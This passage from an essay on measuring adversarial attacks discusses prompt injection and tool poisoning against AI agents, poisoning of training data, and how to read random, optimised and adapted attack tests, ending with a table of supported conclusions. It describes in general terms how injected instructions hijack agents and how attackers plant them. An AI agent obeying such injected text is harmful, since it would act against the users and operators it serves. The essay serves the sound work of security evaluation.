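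If the firm's account is right, this is close to what Kerckhoffs warned about. The attacker needed only public knowledge of the design, and he did not have to search for good settings because the agents were working as intended. The danger came from the file's location and name, so an average over random wordings would not have revealed much about it.

Not everyone who injects prompts is a criminal. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the cloud provider had sent agents prompts asking for local data and their operating instructions, as a measure against abuse, and has said it will stop. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection by August 2026. Google's scans, which found pranks and experiments, ended in February, so their findings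 may already be out of date.

### Why success and failure count differently

A single success with random settings shows that the tested system has a weakness, if the success is real and an attacker could have used those settings. A high success rate with random settings is in one respect more worrying than the same rate from an optimised attack, because the attacker needs no knowledge or skill to achieve it.

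A failure with random settings reveals much less. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a defence has no weakness and that one setting in 100,000 breaks it. He draws 1,000 settings at random, and all of them fail. A weak defence would pass this test 99 per cent of the time, so the probability that the defence is sound rises only from 50 to about 50.25 per cent. Now suppose an expert who has studied the defence would find the working setting four times in five if it existed. If she finds nothing, the probability rises to

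0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83

or 83 per cent. Had either of them succeeded, it would have dropped to zero. The difficulty is that nobody knows how often the expert would find a weakness that exists, and a tester who is proud of his defence will probably guess too high.

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because a defender has to show that no attack works. They also warn against running standard attacks with their default parameters, which suit earlier defences. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out that the gap between the damage known attacks do and the upper limit on damage that a proof can guarantee is especially wide for language models.

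Testers can at least check whether a failed attack was strong enough. Schwinn and colleagues describe two checks from work on images: an attack should do better with a larger budget, and it should always succeed if there is no limit on how far it may change the image. The second check doesn't carry over to language models, because automated attacks often fail on them even without such a limit. A simpler check is to run the attack on the undefended model. The fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini would have failed this check.

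An incident database may contain no reports of gradient attacks because nobody mounts them, or because victims don't notice them or keep quiet. A lack of reports is better evidence that attacks are absent in fields where a successful attack is hard to miss, as when money is stolen, than in fields where the attacker wants to stay hidden.

### Attempts, successes and harm

Even a perfect estimate of a real attacker's success rate would not tell the bank how much to worry. The expected harm in a year also depends on how often people try and how much each success costs:

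expected harm = expected attempts × success rate per attempt × harm per success

Suppose a company receives 10,000 crude injections a year, of which 1 per cent succeed, and each success costs the company $100. The expected loss is $10,000 a year. Suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance each year that a skilled attacker tries an optimised attack, which would succeed 90 per cent of the time and cost the company $1 million if it did. That adds an expected loss of $18,000, so the optimised attack is the bigger problem. If the chance of an attempt is 0.5 per cent instead, the added loss falls to $4,500 and the crude attacks are the bigger problem. A laboratory test can measure the 90 per cent success rate but not the chance of an attempt, on which the order of priority depends.

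Surveys of the web count attempted attacks. Google found 32 per cent more malicious injections on web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025, but did not measure how many agents followed them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports a study by Ox Security of 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026. Among the MCP servers (programs that connect agents to tools and data) that the firm had flagged as suspicious, 22 per cent contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (misleading instructions attached to a tool). Because this figure covers only flagged servers, it does not show what share of all servers are malicious, and it does not measure how often attacks succeed.

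An attack can also get past a defence without doing harm. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that users at five companies had reported over ten months. All had passed every security layer, so a test of the filters would have counted them as successful attacks. But the recipients had recognised them as phishing, and a message that its reader reports may do no damage. The collection is of little use for estimating harm because it leaves out messages that fooled their readers and went unreported.

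It is hard to say who would gain from some attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases presented as real-world attacks on learning systems. In some of them, success would not have given a real attacker what he wanted. In others, academics had attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. Carlini and colleagues concede something similar about altered road signs, a favourite example in the field, because few people stand to make money from harming self-driving cars.

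The three factors also affect one another. Google expects more and better injections because attackers weigh the effort of an attack against what they could gain. In the past, the attacks were difficult, and an agent that fell for one often could not carry out the harmful action reliably. More capable agents are more valuable targets, and attackers can now automate part of their work. A low number of attempts today therefore does not reliably predict how often attackers will target a system that will soon be able to make payments.

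### Is the informed attacker realistic?

Critics think that researchers who assume a very well-informed attacker spend their effort on attacks nobody mounts. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found 88 on attacks against learning systems, of which 78 considered only deep learning. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured the human effort. The critics' case is strong in intrusion detection, where outsiders have neither the gradients nor a way to query the detector. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* argues that defences against gradient attacks there have large drawbacks and little benefit, and that blind changes to the traffic are the more practical attack.

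Grosse and colleagues add that research on poisoning assumes attackers control too much of the training data. In 13 of 16 papers, the attacker altered between 10 and 30 per cent of it, but few of Grosse's participants took that large a share of their data from public sources. This criticism doesn't apply to gradient matching, which altered 1 per cent or less in most of the tests. Many participants used some public data, which an attacker might alter before the company collects it.

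Schwinn and colleagues argue that if a system relies on obscurity, losing that obscurity puts the whole system at risk. Testing against an informed attacker gives a margin of safety that remains after a leak. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, except as a bare minimum, but Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences which stop only poorly informed attackers have value because such attackers are more common.

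Which view is more suitable depends on the defender, and so does the relevance of Pavlovic's objection to Kerckhoffs's principle. A mail provider can soon replace its filter, so it gains from stopping the many spammers who copy old tricks, even if an expert could get through. A developer who has published a model's weights has to plan for expert attackers.

The critics' argument that real attackers use entirely different methods is stronger than their argument that attackers lack knowledge of the system. The margin of safety covers only the kind of attack in the threat model. A detector that withstands the worst possible change of a few pixels may still miss a phishing page that uses a trick from the 1990s. Carlini and colleagues partly agree. They expect a classifier that fails against tiny changes to fail under more realistic conditions too, but they don't claim that a classifier that resists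 tiny changes is safe.

The criticism is much weaker for language models. It came from work on images, malware and network traffic, where the strongest attacks need gradients and attackers seldom have them. An attacker needs only words to attack a chatbot or an agent, and anyone with access to the same product can practise on it. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, human attackers and programs that rewrote text got past defences without using gradients. Most of the real injections found so far are crude, but little stops their writers from improving them.

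### What each kind of test supports

Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to decide first why they are testing, because a test of one spam filter against outsiders will look very different from a worst-case test of a car's vision. Researchers should then report what counted as success, whether the rate is a share of attempts or of targets, how they chose the targets, and how many different attacks produced the successes. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that many successful injections may be repeats of one attack, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

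The table lists what else readers need to know for each kind of test, and what they may conclude from it.

| Test | Supported conclusion | Unsupported conclusion | What the report must state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | If any trial succeeds, the tested system has a weakness. The mean estimates success for someone who draws settings in the same way. | A low rate means the system is secure, or every real attacker will exceed the rate. | What the tester drew at random, from which distribution and how often, and which of these things an attacker could choose |
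| Best fixed setting | An attacker who uses this one setting everywhere can expect about this rate on similar targets. | An attacker who tailors the setting to each target would do no better. | How many settings the tester compared, and whether the rate comes from new cases |
| Adapted attack | An attacker with the same knowledge, access and skill can do at least this well. | A failed attack proves that none exists, or typical attackers do as well as this one. | What the attacker knew, what feedback he got, how much time and computation he used, and how the attack did without the defence |
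| Repeated attempts | Under the test's conditions, this is the chance of at least one success in N tries. | A single try is this likely to work, or a real attacker could make N tries unnoticed. | N, the rate on the first try, the results for each target, and whether the attacker changed his approach between tries |
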